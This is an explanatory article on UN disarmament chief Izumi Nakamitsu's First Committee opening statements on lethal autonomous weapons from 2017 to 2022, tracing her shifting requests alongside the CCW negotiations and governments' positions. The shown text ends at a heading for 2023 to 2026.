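# Izumi Nakamitsu's opening statements to the UN First Committee on autonomous weapons and AI, 2017 to 2026

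## The speech, the speaker and the negotiations behind it

Izumi Nakamitsu is the UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, the Secretary-General's most senior disarmament official. Every October since 2017, she has spoken at the start of the general debate in the First Committee, the General Assembly committee that handles disarmament and international security. Her statement covers the whole field, from nuclear arsenals to small arms. Part of it deals with new military technology, including lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Governments have been raising these weapons at the UN since 2013 and still have no treaty on them. The speeches record what Nakamitsu has asked governments to do about the weapons each year.

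### The First Committee

Every UN member state has a seat on the First Committee. The chair opened the 2019 debate by calling it essential that all 193 delegations take part on equal terms, according to the official record, the United Nations' *First Committee, 3rd meeting* (2019). The committee may take up any disarmament or security question within the scope of the UN Charter. Its session has three stages, according to the United Nations' *Disarmament and International Security (First Committee)*: a general debate, thematic discussions, and action on draft resolutions.

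A draft that the First Committee approves is still only a recommendation to the plenary, the full General Assembly, as NTI's *United Nations First Committee* explains. In 2017, for instance, the committee approved a text on the role of science and technology in disarmament on 31 October, and the plenary adopted it as resolution 72/28 in December, according to a United Nations table of that session's drafts. Even an adopted resolution is not law. Under Article 11 of the Charter, the Assembly makes recommendations to member states or to the Security Council, according to NTI's *United Nations General Assembly*. A resolution can urge governments to negotiate, but it cannot oblige them to give up a weapon.

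It can, however, assign work to the UN's own staff. India told the committee in 2019 that the Secretary-General had reported on new military technologies, including autonomous ones, because a 2018 resolution required it. The statement appears in *High-level concerns on killer robots at UN* (2019), a collection of that autumn's speeches from Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons.

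The High Representative speaks before the governments do. *Statements from First Committee 2018* (Reaching Critical Will, 2018) lists the chair first on 8 October 2018, followed by Nakamitsu and then Indonesia for the Non-Aligned Movement. In 2019 the President of the General Assembly spoke between the chair and her. She therefore sets out an agenda rather than replying to one, though it is doubtful how far it can change anyone's position. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the committee, calls its discussion "largely static" and puts most of the blame on national governments, which expect their delegates to keep to the official line.

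### The High Representative

Secretary-General António Guterres announced Nakamitsu's appointment on 29 March 2017. The Japan Times (2017) quoted her as promising to support him "in his efforts to make the world a safer place". She took up the post on 1 May, according to ITU's *Izumi Nakamitsu*, five months before her first October speech.

The post puts her in charge of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which says its mandate comes from the priorities in General Assembly resolutions. GICHD's *United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA)* (2022) describes the office as giving "substantive and organisational support" to the bodies where states work out rules, including the First Committee. Nakamitsu answers to the man who appointed her, but governments set her office's tasks. She cannot vote in the committee, table a resolution or start a negotiation, and only states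 can conclude a treaty she calls for.

This makes it hard to tell her view from his. Introducing the subject of artificial intelligence in 2019, she said that she wanted to "reiterate the Secretary-General's strong position on the issue". In the United Nations record, the position itself, a call for prohibition, then appears in a sentence with no attribution. Anyone quoting that sentence alone would take it for her opinion. Her use of "I" is not much help either, since elsewhere in the same speech she says "I call on States" to bring the nuclear test-ban treaty into force, which is long-standing UN policy. Sometimes someone else delivers her remarks, as her colleague Anja Kaspersen did to the expert group on autonomous weapons in August 2018, according to UNODA's statement archive.

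Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so all ten speeches from 2017 to 2026 fall within his tenure, and there has been no change of Secretary-General that might have helped to separate her views from his. The closest thing to a visible difference between them comes from outside the First Committee. In November 2026, after talks in Geneva had ended without a commitment to binding rules, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that she hailed a "significant achievement", while allowing that the glass might be half empty and citing Guterres's hope for a legally binding deal that year. Her remarks may reflect a difference of opinion, or they may equally be what an official says when her office has to service the next two years of talks. It is safest to read an opening statement as the position of the Secretary-General's side of the UN, in words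 that she was willing to deliver.

### Autonomous weapons, drones and military AI

States have not agreed on a legal definition of LAWS. The working definition above depends on who or what picks the target, and campaigners use much the same criterion. Stop Killer Robots (2019) told the First Committee that a treaty should cover systems in which "the object to be attacked is determined by sensors rather than by humans".

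An ordinary armed drone falls outside that test because a person operating it remotely decides what to strike. Nakamitsu kept the two apart in 2019. She treated armed drones as a problem because they are easy to acquire and seen as posing little risk to the user, and she asked for more transparency, accountability and oversight. She discussed autonomous weapons later in the speech, under artificial intelligence, and proposed a different remedy. Delegations in the committee do not always make the distinction so clearly. On 14 October 2019 Cuba asked for a ban on autonomous weapons but only regulation of semi-autonomous ones, including attack drones. On 29 October it referred to "lethal autonomous weapons, such as attack drones". A drone with software that lets it choose its own targets belongs in both categories.

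AI in the military domain covers all military uses of AI, including autonomous weapons and software that sifts intelligence or advises a commander. A system that recommends a target to an officer, who then orders the strike, is military AI but not an autonomous weapon. The two subjects are easy to conflate. In 2019 Nakamitsu began with "the peace and security implications of artificial intelligence", went straight on to machines that kill without human involvement, and did not mention other military uses. More discussion of AI in a speech does not necessarily mean more discussion of autonomous weapons.

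Definitions also affect how much a proposal would restrict the states that make it. China said in 2019 that it wanted a legally binding instrument on "fully-autonomous" lethal weapons. In the same statement, it called LAWS a concept of future weapons that did not yet exist and asked for agreement on definition and scope first. A treaty on those terms might ban very few of the weapons that armies were planning to buy.

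### The Geneva talks and the consensus rule

The negotiations that her speeches refer to take place mostly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a framework treaty. The convention itself contains the general rules, and separate protocols, five so far, cover particular kinds of weapon. A treaty on autonomous weapons could be added as another protocol. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on autonomous weapons began its work in 2017. The group can agree on conclusions and recommend them, but the states that belong to the convention decide whether to adopt them. In 2019, for example, it recommended that they endorse eleven non-binding guiding principles.

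ABC News puts the number of states in the CCW at 128, so about a third of the governments listening to Nakamitsu in New York have no part in its decisions. The 128 decide by consensus, which in the CCW means that a single state can block a proposal.

The review conference of November 2026 showed how this works on a text. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account. It appeared in a publication of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and some of its account of the closed sessions is hearsay, but the sequence of drafts is specific. Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday night the supporters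 gave up "protocol" for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the draft on screen still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both were gone. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The majority made every concession in that sequence. If the conference had failed, Russia would have lost nothing it wanted, while the majority would not have had even a mandate for more talks. A state in Russia's position can wait and hardly needs to argue.

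The General Assembly can vote instead, and no single state can block a resolution there. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* indicates how large a majority is available. But General Assembly resolutions on these weapons are only recommendations, and the states most able to build the weapons can vote against a resolution and continue developing them.

### What a speech can ask for

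In October 2019 governments were already asking for very different things. Their statements, collected by Stop Killer Robots, cover the full range of remedies open to Nakamitsu, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

| Remedy | What it would mean | A state asking for it in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Continued discussion | States keep meeting and take on no new commitment | India: more "substantive technical discussions" in the expert group |
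| Non-binding principles | States agree on standards, but ignoring them breaks no treaty | Australia: additional guiding principles |
| Regulation of unstated legal force | States accept limits or a "framework", which may or may not be law | Finland: an "effective normative framework" |
| Legally binding instrument | A treaty or protocol obliges the states that join it | Austria: immediate negotiations on a treaty to ensure meaningful human control |
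| Outright prohibition | International law forbids the weapons | Namibia: a protocol prohibiting them |

The middle row is the most difficult. In 2019, at least 16 foreign ministers signed a declaration in favour of "developing a normative framework", and Stop Killer Robots asked at the time whether that meant informal guidelines or a new treaty. Nobody could say, which is presumably why so many governments could sign. "Regulation" and "rules" are just as ambiguous, and a speech that uses them without the words "legally binding" belongs in that row even if the speaker had a treaty in mind.

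The last two rows overlap, since a ban needs a treaty to put it into law and a treaty may ban some weapons while only restricting others. In 2019 the campaign itself asked for both a prohibition on systems that would not allow meaningful human control and positive obligations for the rest. A speaker can also condemn a weapon in the strongest terms and ask for very little procedurally. Saying that international law should forbid a machine specifies what the law should contain, but not who should negotiate it, in which forum or by what date.

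### Scripts, records and her other remarks

Most of the speeches exist both as a script, which the speaker's office prepares beforehand, and as a verbatim record. The First Committee is the only one of the General Assembly's Main Committees with a right to verbatim records. These records are edited despite their name. Verbatim reporters work from the written statement and the sound recording, correct the grammar, check quotations and keep to a uniform style, according to the United Nations' *Verbatim reporting*.

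The differences are usually small. In the 2019 record, Nakamitsu asks for further work so that people "remain in control over the use of force at all times". Stop Killer Robots, which quoted the speech that autumn, gives the phrase as "remain at all times in control over the use of force". The meaning is the same, and either she changed the order as she spoke or an editor changed it afterwards. Even so, such differences make it risky to base an argument on the position of a phrase, especially because the speeches word the requirement of human control differently from year to year.

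The UN now also publishes automatic transcripts of its meetings. They come out sooner than the official records, but the UN's *What is this?* warns against citing them as authoritative. One transcript of the chair opening the First Committee gives the General Assembly's 80th session as the "18th session".

Nakamitsu's other speeches can also be mistaken for the opening statement. UNODA's archive lists 63 statements for 2019 alone, and she often addresses the First Committee, or an audience close to it, more than once in the same October. On 17 October 2018, nine days after her opening statement, she joined six other officials for a "high-level exchange" on the state of disarmament. The committee has held such exchanges since 2004, under a resolution that asks each Main Committee to question senior UN officials. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 10th meeting* (2018), she says that her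 opening remarks dealt with problems and that she will now turn to "some possible solutions". She reports that plans have been published for 38 of the 40 actions in the Secretary-General's new disarmament agenda, then discusses nuclear risk, biological weapons, outer space and hypersonic missiles. Her prepared remarks that day do not mention autonomous weapons.

A reader who took them for her speech of that year would conclude that she had dropped the subject. In 2019, a reader could just as easily make the opposite error by mistaking her remarks at a side event for the opening statement. Stop Killer Robots organised the event, held on 21 October, eleven days after the opening statement. She repeated Guterres's call for a ban and praised the campaigners for their "tireless efforts". Her audience there had come to hear about autonomous weapons, while the opening statement is addressed to every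 government, including those building such weapons, and also has to cover other subjects.

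## 2017 and 2018: support for formal talks

Much of Nakamitsu's first opening statement, on 2 October 2017, was about nuclear weapons, especially North Korea's. In *Remarks by Ms. Izumi Nakamitsu at the opening meeting*, Nakamitsu (2017) told delegates that people in the region, "including in my home country", Japan, were again living in fear of a nuclear attack. She then discussed the Iran nuclear deal, chemical attacks in Syria, explosive weapons in populated areas, improvised bombs, small arms and ammunition. She addressed new technology last, calling cyberspace, autonomous weapons and outer space "the so-called frontier issues".

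Nakamitsu's 2017 speech of about 1,600 words included one 31-word sentence on autonomous weapons, compared with two sentences each on cyberspace and outer space. She said that rapid advances in artificial intelligence, civilian as well as military, "should continue to give impetus for formal deliberations" on these weapons within the CCW. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Outreach at the UN in New York*, a round-up of that month's debate, includes the same sentence word for word. The United Nations' *General Assembly official records, 72nd session* (2017) lists the official record of the meeting as document A/C.1/72/PV.2.

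The sentence is mild. She named no danger specific to these weapons and did not mention human control, a ban or a treaty. Earlier in the speech she was bolder, but only in general terms. She said the taboos against chemical weapons and nuclear testing had held, and that this should give states hope of creating new norms where they were "badly needed", including where "emerging military technologies" affect the protection of civilians. She did not apply this to autonomous weapons herself, though a delegate could have.

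### Why she asked only for talks

"Formal" was probably the most important word. Governments had discussed autonomous weapons at three informal expert meetings, the last in April 2016, and agreed that December to set up the Group of Governmental Experts. The group had still not met when Nakamitsu spoke ten months later. Its session planned for August 2017 was cancelled because some states had not paid their share of the CCW's costs. The United States complained that this had cut the group's time from ten days to five. Those five days were due to begin on 13 November, six weeks after Nakamitsu's statement.

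So she was asking for something that governments had already agreed to and then failed to pay for. A call for a treaty would have preempted a group that had yet to hold its first session and had a mandate only to discuss. She also had no call for a ban from Guterres to pass on. The campaign had been urging him to make one since he took office at the start of 2017, but he first did so in November 2018, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN head calls for a ban* (2018).

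Governments also disagreed widely. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 34 governments that had raised the weapons in the committee by 24 October 2017. Cuba, Ecuador and Pakistan wanted a ban. Russia called the subject "quite a premature topic" and opposed any attempt to speed up the work, while the United Kingdom said that such weapons "do not and may never exist". Germany looked forward to discussing policy guidelines and best practices. Even the campaign, which wanted a ban as soon as possible, asked for more meetings, at least four weeks of them in 2018, to prepare for negotiating a protocol.

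None of this explains why she left out human control. The Nordic countries raised it on the day she spoke. On 10 October the International Committee of the Red Cross told delegates that the Geneva discussions had shown "broad agreement among States" on keeping it. She could have said the same without going further than others already had. She also knew the campaigners' case, having met their coordinator, Mary Wareham, and the Nobel peace laureate Jody Williams at the end of June. She may have had little time for the subject in a speech about a nuclear crisis, but caution in a new post would explain the omission equally well.

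### Her remarks on emerging technologies, 11 October 2017

Nine days later she had a whole speech for the subject. The committee's high-level exchange with senior officials dealt that year with emerging technologies, and the United Nations record of 11 October has her remarks in full. (They appear under 12 October in UNODA's *High Representative Statements (2017)* (2017).)

This time she described the risks. Advanced states might start arms races by seeking a perceived advantage or trying to cancel out a rival's, and she already heard "echoes of this" in recent statements about AI and in defence strategies built on unmanned and autonomous technologies. Governments might go to war more readily if they expected no casualties, and the speed and scale of a war could make escalation harder to control. She reported serious concerns about accountability, especially for cyberattacks and autonomous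 weapons, and warned that portable, commercially available technology could reach armed groups as well as states. Her most concrete example was a network of autonomous drones that used satellites for guidance and facial-recognition software for targeting.

She also worried about who controlled the technology, because private companies were doing most of the inventing in a field she called "largely ungoverned". She wanted ways to bring industry "inside the tent". She also said innovation was outpacing international deliberation, "arguably by orders of magnitude".

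She was hardly more definite about the remedy than before. She put six questions to governments, including how much regulation the new weapons required and whether to "consider new instruments and initiatives". An instrument may or may not be a treaty, and asking the question committed nobody to one. For autonomous weapons she again pointed to the CCW, where "a formal intergovernmental expert process" would begin in November. The choice of forum went back to 2013, when the Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters recommended working through an existing body such as the CCW. She still did not mention human control or a ban. Lack of time may explain why she named no risks on 2 October, but she asked for nothing stronger than talks even when she had more time.

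### The Secretary-General's words, 8 October 2018

By October 2018 the Korean crisis had eased, and Nakamitsu welcomed the summits between the two Koreas and between North Korea and the United States. She said nuclear risks remained unacceptably high, and she again discussed weapons of mass destruction first. She turned to new technology just past the middle of the speech, after conventional arms. The Arabic edition of the verbatim record, the United Nations' *اللجنة الأولى الجلسة 2* (2018), contains the whole passage.

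Everything Nakamitsu said about autonomous weapons in her 2018 statement came from Guterres. She recalled that in his address to the General Assembly on 25 September he had spoken about new technologies and war, and had singled out the weaponisation of AI as a growing concern. She then read out four sentences from the address, whose English text is in Reaching Critical Will's *UNGA Disarmament Index 2018* (2018). Guterres had said that weapons that could select and attack targets by themselves raised "multiple alarms" and could set off new arms races. He had added that weaker oversight of weapons would affect efforts to contain threats, prevent escalation and comply with humanitarian and human rights law. Campaigners picked up the last sentence, in which he called machines "with the discretion and power to take human life" a "morally repugnant" prospect.

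Ten days later Asaro (2018), speaking for the campaign in *Statement to the UN General Assembly First Committee*, told delegates that the UN disarmament chief had "reminded" them of these words. The description is accurate, because Nakamitsu added no request of her own about the weapons. She ended the passage by reporting that Guterres had encouraged states to use the UN as a platform for drawing attention to these issues and for building a safe digital future. Later she said that the rules-based international order needed constant strengthening to keep up with new developments, which could apply to AI or to almost any other topic in the speech.

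She also left out what his address said about the Geneva talks. Guterres had said that he was encouraged by the "ten possible guiding principles" the expert group had drawn up in August, and that more work would be needed. Nakamitsu did not mention the principles, the group or the CCW.

| | 2 October 2017 | 8 October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Space | One sentence of 31 words, near the end | A quotation of 68 words in English, plus a short introduction, just past the middle |
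| Named risks | None specific to autonomous weapons; frontier issues include "potentially dangerous and destabilizing" capabilities | Arms races, escalation, weaker oversight and compliance with the law, as well as a moral objection |
| Remedy | Formal talks | None specific to these weapons |
| Forum | The CCW | The UN in general |
| Whose words | Her own | Guterres's |

Delegates therefore heard much more in 2018 about why these weapons were dangerous, and less about what to do.

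### What had changed in between

In May 2018 Secretary-General Guterres launched a disarmament agenda, *Securing Our Common Future*, which set out many concerns about autonomous weapons. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, he offered to help states work out rules, possibly including "legally binding arrangements", to keep people always in charge of the use of force. Nakamitsu had mentioned neither human control nor a possible treaty in her 2017 speech, but both were part of Guterres's published policy five months before she spoke again.

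Guterres offered only to help states that wanted new measures, and a treaty was just one form those measures might take. Nakamitsu told the committee on 17 October 2018 that the agenda was his "own initiative for the United Nations system", according to the United Nations record. It required nothing of governments, but UN bodies had committed themselves to 114 steps and activities under the plans published by then, and she expected them to finish most of the work by the end of 2021.

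She promoted the agenda in her opening statement, announcing its implementation plan and thanking the governments that had offered money or political backing. She told delegates that autonomous weapons were repugnant and, a few minutes later, that the Secretary-General had a plan for disarmament, but she did not connect the two or mention what the agenda offered on autonomous weapons.

The September address gave her stronger language, but it did not call for a ban. A government could agree that the weapons were "morally repugnant" and still oppose a treaty. Guterres called for a ban only in November, a month after her speech. At the Web Summit, a technology conference in Portugal, he said that such machines "should be banned by international law", and at the Paris Peace Forum on 11 November he called on states to ban them.

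The expert group had now met in Geneva, and its members disagreed about what should follow. Asaro told the committee that at the August meeting a majority of states had proposed opening negotiations on a new treaty in 2019, while Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States had explicitly rejected negotiating new law. The group could agree only to recommend continuing under its existing discussion mandate, and the CCW's members were to decide in November. In New York, at least 49 countries raised the issue of autonomous weapons during the session. Austria called for a legally binding instrument on the day Nakamitsu spoke.

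In 2017 a request for formal talks had suited nearly everyone. If Nakamitsu had repeated it in 2018, she might have seemed to side with the states that wanted only talks, while a call for negotiations would have set her against the four states that had refused them. She avoided both problems by quoting Guterres on the morality of the weapons, though whether that was her reason is a guess. She may also have preferred to leave the matter to the meetings in Geneva, since she had other chances to address it there. Her colleague Kaspersen delivered remarks for her to the expert group in April and August, and to the CCW's annual meeting on 21 November, according to UNODA's *High Representative Statements (2018)* (2018).

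Once Guterres had called for a ban, Nakamitsu repeated the call but attributed it to him. In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and Global Peace and Security*, an interview with Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs* late that year, she said that she herself remained hopeful of ensuring "that humans retain control over weapons and the use of force". She then said that the Secretary-General had taken "a very strong position" and had stated that machines with the power to kill should be banned. She added that several states, civil society organisations and AI researchers shared his position, but did not say whether she did.

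## 2019 to 2022: a call for prohibition and the years after it

Nakamitsu's opening statement of 10 October 2019 was the first in which she called for a prohibition on autonomous weapons. She spoke three days later than planned. The United Nations press summary *Opening First Committee's General Debate, Delegates Warn of Fragile Security Landscape* reports that delegations had been at odds over the host country's issuing of visas and did not agree to start the debate until 8 October. Nakamitsu asked delegations to begin "in full on the substantive work of their mandate".

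### The speech of 10 October 2019

Nakamitsu again addressed new technology after nuclear, chemical and conventional weapons. According to the official United Nations record, she grouped together cyber tools, artificial intelligence, drones, space technology and hypersonic weapons, and said they were "evolving faster than our normative, legal and regulatory structures can keep up with". She had made much the same complaint in separate remarks in October 2017, but this time she included it in her opening statement and gave recent examples. She cited a rise in cyberattacks and, while discussing armed drones, the previous month's attacks on Saudi Arabia.

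Her proposals varied by technology. On cyberattacks, she pointed to two UN groups that states had already set up. She wanted more oversight of drones and norms of behaviour for outer space, but offered nothing specific on hypersonic weapons. She called for a ban only under artificial intelligence, saying that machines able to kill with no human involved were politically unacceptable and morally repugnant, and "should be prohibited by international law".

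The call was Guterres's, by then eleven months old, and the United Nations press summary credits it to him outright.

She did not ask anyone to negotiate the ban on autonomous weapons, and she named no forum or date for a treaty. Earlier in the speech she had called on states to redouble their efforts towards "negotiations on a treaty prohibiting the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons", so she was willing to ask for treaty talks when UN policy supported them.

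The ban was also narrower than it sounds, because it applied to machines that kill "without human involvement". A government could argue that an officer who launches a weapon is involved even if the weapon then picks its own target. Her next sentence set a higher standard, that humans should stay in control of the use of force "at all times". But she presented that as work still to be done, and did not say that international law should forbid every weapon that fell short of it. The passage was about 100 words long, roughly three times its length in 2017.

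### The eleven guiding principles

Nakamitsu called the expert group's guiding principles "a step forward". The group had agreed on ten of them in August 2018 and added an eleventh, on human-machine interaction, in 2019.

| Principle | Substance |
|---|---|
| (a) | International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies fully to all weapons systems, including LAWS |
| (b) | Humans must keep responsibility for decisions on using weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines |
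| (c) | Human-machine interaction, whatever its form and at whatever stage of a weapon's life, should ensure that its use complies with the law |
| (d) | States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command and control |
| (e) | States must determine whether international law would forbid a new weapon when they develop or acquire it |
| (f) | States should consider physical security, hacking, proliferation and the risk of terrorists obtaining the weapons |
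| (g) | Risk assessment should be part of design, testing and deployment |
| (h) | States should consider how the technology might help them comply with the law |
| (i) | Policy should not treat the machines as if they were human |
| (j) | Policy should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology |
| (k) | The CCW, which seeks to balance military necessity and humanitarian concerns, is an appropriate framework for the subject |

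None of the principles forbids a weapon or requires a person to control each use of force. Principle (c) calls for "interaction", which may take various forms, and (d) for a chain of command. The Netherlands said in 2020 that the principles reflected a common understanding that humans must have "some form of control", which is about the strongest reading the text supports. When Nakamitsu said that more work remained to keep humans in control, she identified a real gap in the principles. InDepthNews' *UN Role in Restraining the Dark Side of Emerging Technology* reduces the principles to two points, that humanitarian law applies to new systems and that human responsibility cannot be delegated, and reports that most states thought the outcome far from adequate.

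The principles are not legally binding. The expert group affirmed them and the CCW's members endorsed them at their annual meeting in November 2019, but no state signed or ratified them, as states must do before a CCW protocol binds them. A government that skips the risk assessment in (g) therefore breaks no treaty. Attacking civilians with an autonomous weapon is illegal only because of humanitarian law, which already bound governments before the principles were adopted.

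### What governments and campaigners wanted in October 2019

On the day Nakamitsu spoke, Indonesia, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, told the committee that there was an "urgent need" for a legally binding instrument. Its short statement gave few reasons, but individual members gave more in the extracts that Stop Killer Robots collected. Pakistan said that the weapons would make wars easier to start and that handing life-and-death decisions to machines was inherently unethical. Egypt dismissed non-binding norms as "interim steps" that could not provide sufficient long-term guarantees. The movement was less united than its statement suggests, since India, also a member, asked only for more technical discussions.

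Austria and Brazil, which were not speaking for the movement, argued mainly that time was running out. Austria wanted law in place "before we are overtaken by facts on the ground". Brazil said the window for a legal framework was closing quickly and that the expert group's latest report fell short because it contained no clear mandate to negotiate.

On 18 October, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots told the committee that vague "normative frameworks" and additional guiding principles were "a form of diplomatic treading water", and that an effective legal instrument was both necessary and achievable. The criticism was partly fair, because the eleven principles left states free to build any weapon they could lawfully have built before. But Germany pointed out that the group was for the first time recommending that the CCW's members take action, if only to endorse the principles, which was some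 progress for a body that works by consensus.

Many states wanted to keep working within the CCW. Estonia said that the convention brought together the right expertise, and France made a similar point. Israel valued the convention's balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations. Finland called the Geneva group "the only game in town" and wanted a result that every party could commit to. Russia supported continued discussion but was sceptical of any decision, arguing that states could not agree on the basic characteristics of such weapons without working models.

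Cuba, China and Guatemala wanted a binding instrument and supported working on it within the CCW. States disagreed mostly about what the talks should produce. Poland made the clearest case against a treaty, arguing that because technology changes so quickly, legally binding instruments "might not provide us with adequate solutions" and states should start with transparency and confidence-building measures. Austria and Brazil had argued that the speed of change was a reason to have a treaty.

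Nakamitsu's complaint that technology was outrunning the rules could therefore support either side, and by then it was standard UN language. The Secretary-General's 2020 report on science and technology raises the same concern about governance falling behind (copy hosted by Normandie pour la Paix, 2020, a French peace forum). It adds that governing new weapons should not hamper any state's economic and technological growth.

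Supporters of a treaty could quote the call for prohibition in her speech, while supporters of the existing talks could quote her praise for the principles. On 17 October, Liechtenstein suggested that the urgency the Secretary-General and many states attached to the issue might justify bringing the expert group's discussions to the General Assembly.

### October 2020: human control in a pandemic session

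The next opening statement, on 9 October 2020, came during the COVID-19 pandemic. The committee had to adapt to physical-distancing guidelines, according to its report on the *Role of science and technology in the context of international security* (2020). Reaching Critical Will's *The UNGA First Committee concludes its 75th session with attacks on multilateralism* (2020) describes a session with few in-person meetings and no campaigners in the room.

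The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *75th UN Assembly* (2020) quotes Nakamitsu as warning that the pandemic had not slowed "the ceaseless development of new technology" and urging diplomatic progress so that "humans remain in control of weapons and the use of force". The UN press summary of her speech, *Opening General Debate, First Committee Warns of New Arms Race*, covers her warnings about nuclear arsenals, chemical weapons, bioterrorism and outer space, but does not mention AI or autonomous weapons.

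Those two fragments do not show whether she repeated the call for prohibition. Campaigners for a ban also left the call out of their round-up of her 2019 speech, quoting only what she said about human control. The UN's press officers reported the call that year but omitted the guiding principles. An omission from either source is therefore weak evidence that she did not say something.

Nakamitsu kept the 2019 requirement of human control, in words close to those she had used for her own hopes in a late 2018 interview with the *Journal of International Affairs*. It was also the easier half of the 2019 position to defend, since almost all states at that year's Geneva talks agreed on the need to preserve meaningful human control, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Diplomatic talks re-convene*. They did not agree that this required a treaty. Austria, which thought it did, was still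 quoting Guterres in October 2020, when it told the committee that it shared his view of such weapons as "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant". Guterres had not withdrawn that position, whether or not Nakamitsu repeated it.

The negotiators also lost time to the pandemic. They had given themselves until the CCW's review conference at the end of 2021 to produce recommendations. The expert group met in September 2020 and planned a second session for November. Governments tried to fill the gaps with other events. Germany held the first virtual meeting on the subject, and Austria invited states to a conference in Vienna in 2021.

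### October 2021: responsibility and accountability

On 4 October 2021, Nakamitsu began with military spending, which had reached almost $2 trillion a year, and rising nuclear risks. The UN press summary, *Delegates Voice Concern Over States Engaging in Arms Race*, covers her remarks on autonomous weapons in one sentence. According to the summary, she stressed that people must remain responsible for how these weapons are developed and used, because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". The summary of her statement does not mention AI by name. It reports her more general warning that new technologies gave a growing number of actors the capacity to disrupt global stability.

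The sentence on autonomous weapons is nearly identical to guiding principle (b). Nakamitsu had said two years earlier that the guiding principles did not go far enough, but if the summary is accurate, she was now asking states to follow one of them.

Human responsibility is a weaker demand than human control. A commander who sends out a weapon that selects its own targets can still answer for the result before a court. A state could therefore keep the weapon and meet a demand for human responsibility, but it would break a rule that a person must decide on each use of force. Every member of the CCW, including those that opposed a treaty, had endorsed the responsibility principle, so it was safe to repeat two months before the review conference.

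The summary contains no call for prohibition, although its 2019 counterpart did. This is some evidence that Nakamitsu left it out, but a press officer condensing a long speech could also have cut it. The policy had not changed. On 21 September, The Washington Times (2021) quoted Guterres as saying that autonomous weapons "should be banned", though he admitted that states had reached no consensus on regulating them. He also said that such weapons could already choose targets and kill people without human interference, which contradicted Russia's 2019 argument that no working models existed. If Nakamitsu did leave out the call for a ban, she was more cautious than the Secretary-General had been two weeks earlier.

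She spoke to the committee again on 8 October, in a virtual dialogue. According to the United Nations' *Cooperation, Multilateralism Must Replace Tensions, Division, Disarmament Chief Tells First Committee*, she said that technology was advancing at unprecedented speed while multilateral discussions were still recovering from the pandemic. She presented a report by the Secretary-General that covered AI and autonomous technologies, and recommended that states build reviews of new science into their disarmament work, without proposing a new rule.

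### The review conference of December 2021

The CCW's members hold a review conference about every five years, and many governments had promised results on autonomous weapons at the one in December 2021. A week after Nakamitsu's speech, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called that conference a "critical juncture" for disarmament and humanitarian law in its *Statement at 76th United Nations General Assembly, First Committee General debate* (2021). The ICRC had backed new binding rules on autonomous weapons in May 2021.

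The main dispute was whether existing law was enough. According to Human Rights Watch (2021), most CCW members at the expert group's meeting in September and October 2021 called for a new legally binding instrument, while a minority replied that humanitarian law could already deal with any problem the weapons raised. The minority could draw some support from the guiding principles. Under principle (a), which everyone had agreed to, humanitarian law "applies fully", so a government could ask what a treaty would add. Human Rights Watch, which wanted a treaty, answered that the law needed clarifying and strengthening, and that the weapons also raised ethical, accountability and security concerns.

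The conference's members could not agree to open negotiations on a treaty, or on any substantive rules beyond the eleven principles. They gave the expert group ten more days of meetings in 2022 to consider proposals and work out possible measures by consensus, which left the majority with more or less the same mandate to talk as before. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had said in 2020 that governments would need to find another forum if the conference did not launch negotiations.

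### October 2022: an "effective international instrument"

When Nakamitsu spoke on 3 October 2022, Russia had invaded Ukraine and had just claimed to annex four of its regions. She called for an end to the "devastating and senseless war" and asked all nuclear-armed states to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, according to the United Nations' *Dangers Posed by Nuclear Weapons Back in Global Spotlight*. She discussed the CCW only after covering the nuclear treaties and chemical weapons.

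In the summary's wording, she shared "the frustration of the slow pace of progress" and of the expert group's inability "to capture the full extent of convergences in an agreed document". She urged states to speed up and narrow their differences "on a pathway leading to an effective international instrument". The summary has no reference to human control, a prohibition or AI. It lists other technologies she thought might threaten peace, including quantum technology, biotechnology and human enhancement.

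The call for prohibition is missing from the summary for a second year, and again it is unclear whether she or the summariser left it out. But her request to governments had become more definite. In 2019 she had said what the law should forbid but had left open how states would get there. In 2022 she wanted the expert group's work to end in an instrument, and she told governments to hurry. The summary does not record her saying what the instrument should contain or whether it should be legally binding. "Effective" could describe a treaty, but a government that preferred a political declaration could also use the word for its own proposal.

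Nakamitsu's view that the group had failed to capture its convergences was optimistic, because it implied that states agreed on more than they had managed to write down. That was probably true of human control, but much less true of the need for new law, on which they had been openly divided a year earlier.

The war made agreement even harder. The United States told the committee that day that Russia had single-handedly blocked consensus at that year's review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Denmark, speaking for the Nordic countries, said the same. Russia could also block consensus in the CCW, so the instrument Nakamitsu was asking for needed Russia's consent. In the same speech, she said that annexing another state's territory violated the UN Charter.

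On 21 October, governments showed that they could agree outside the consensus rule when 70 states delivered a *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) to the committee. They included Ecuador and Namibia, which had supported a ban in 2019, as well as France, Germany and Japan, which had been content that year to build on the guiding principles.

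## 2023 to 2026: the treaty deadline and military AI

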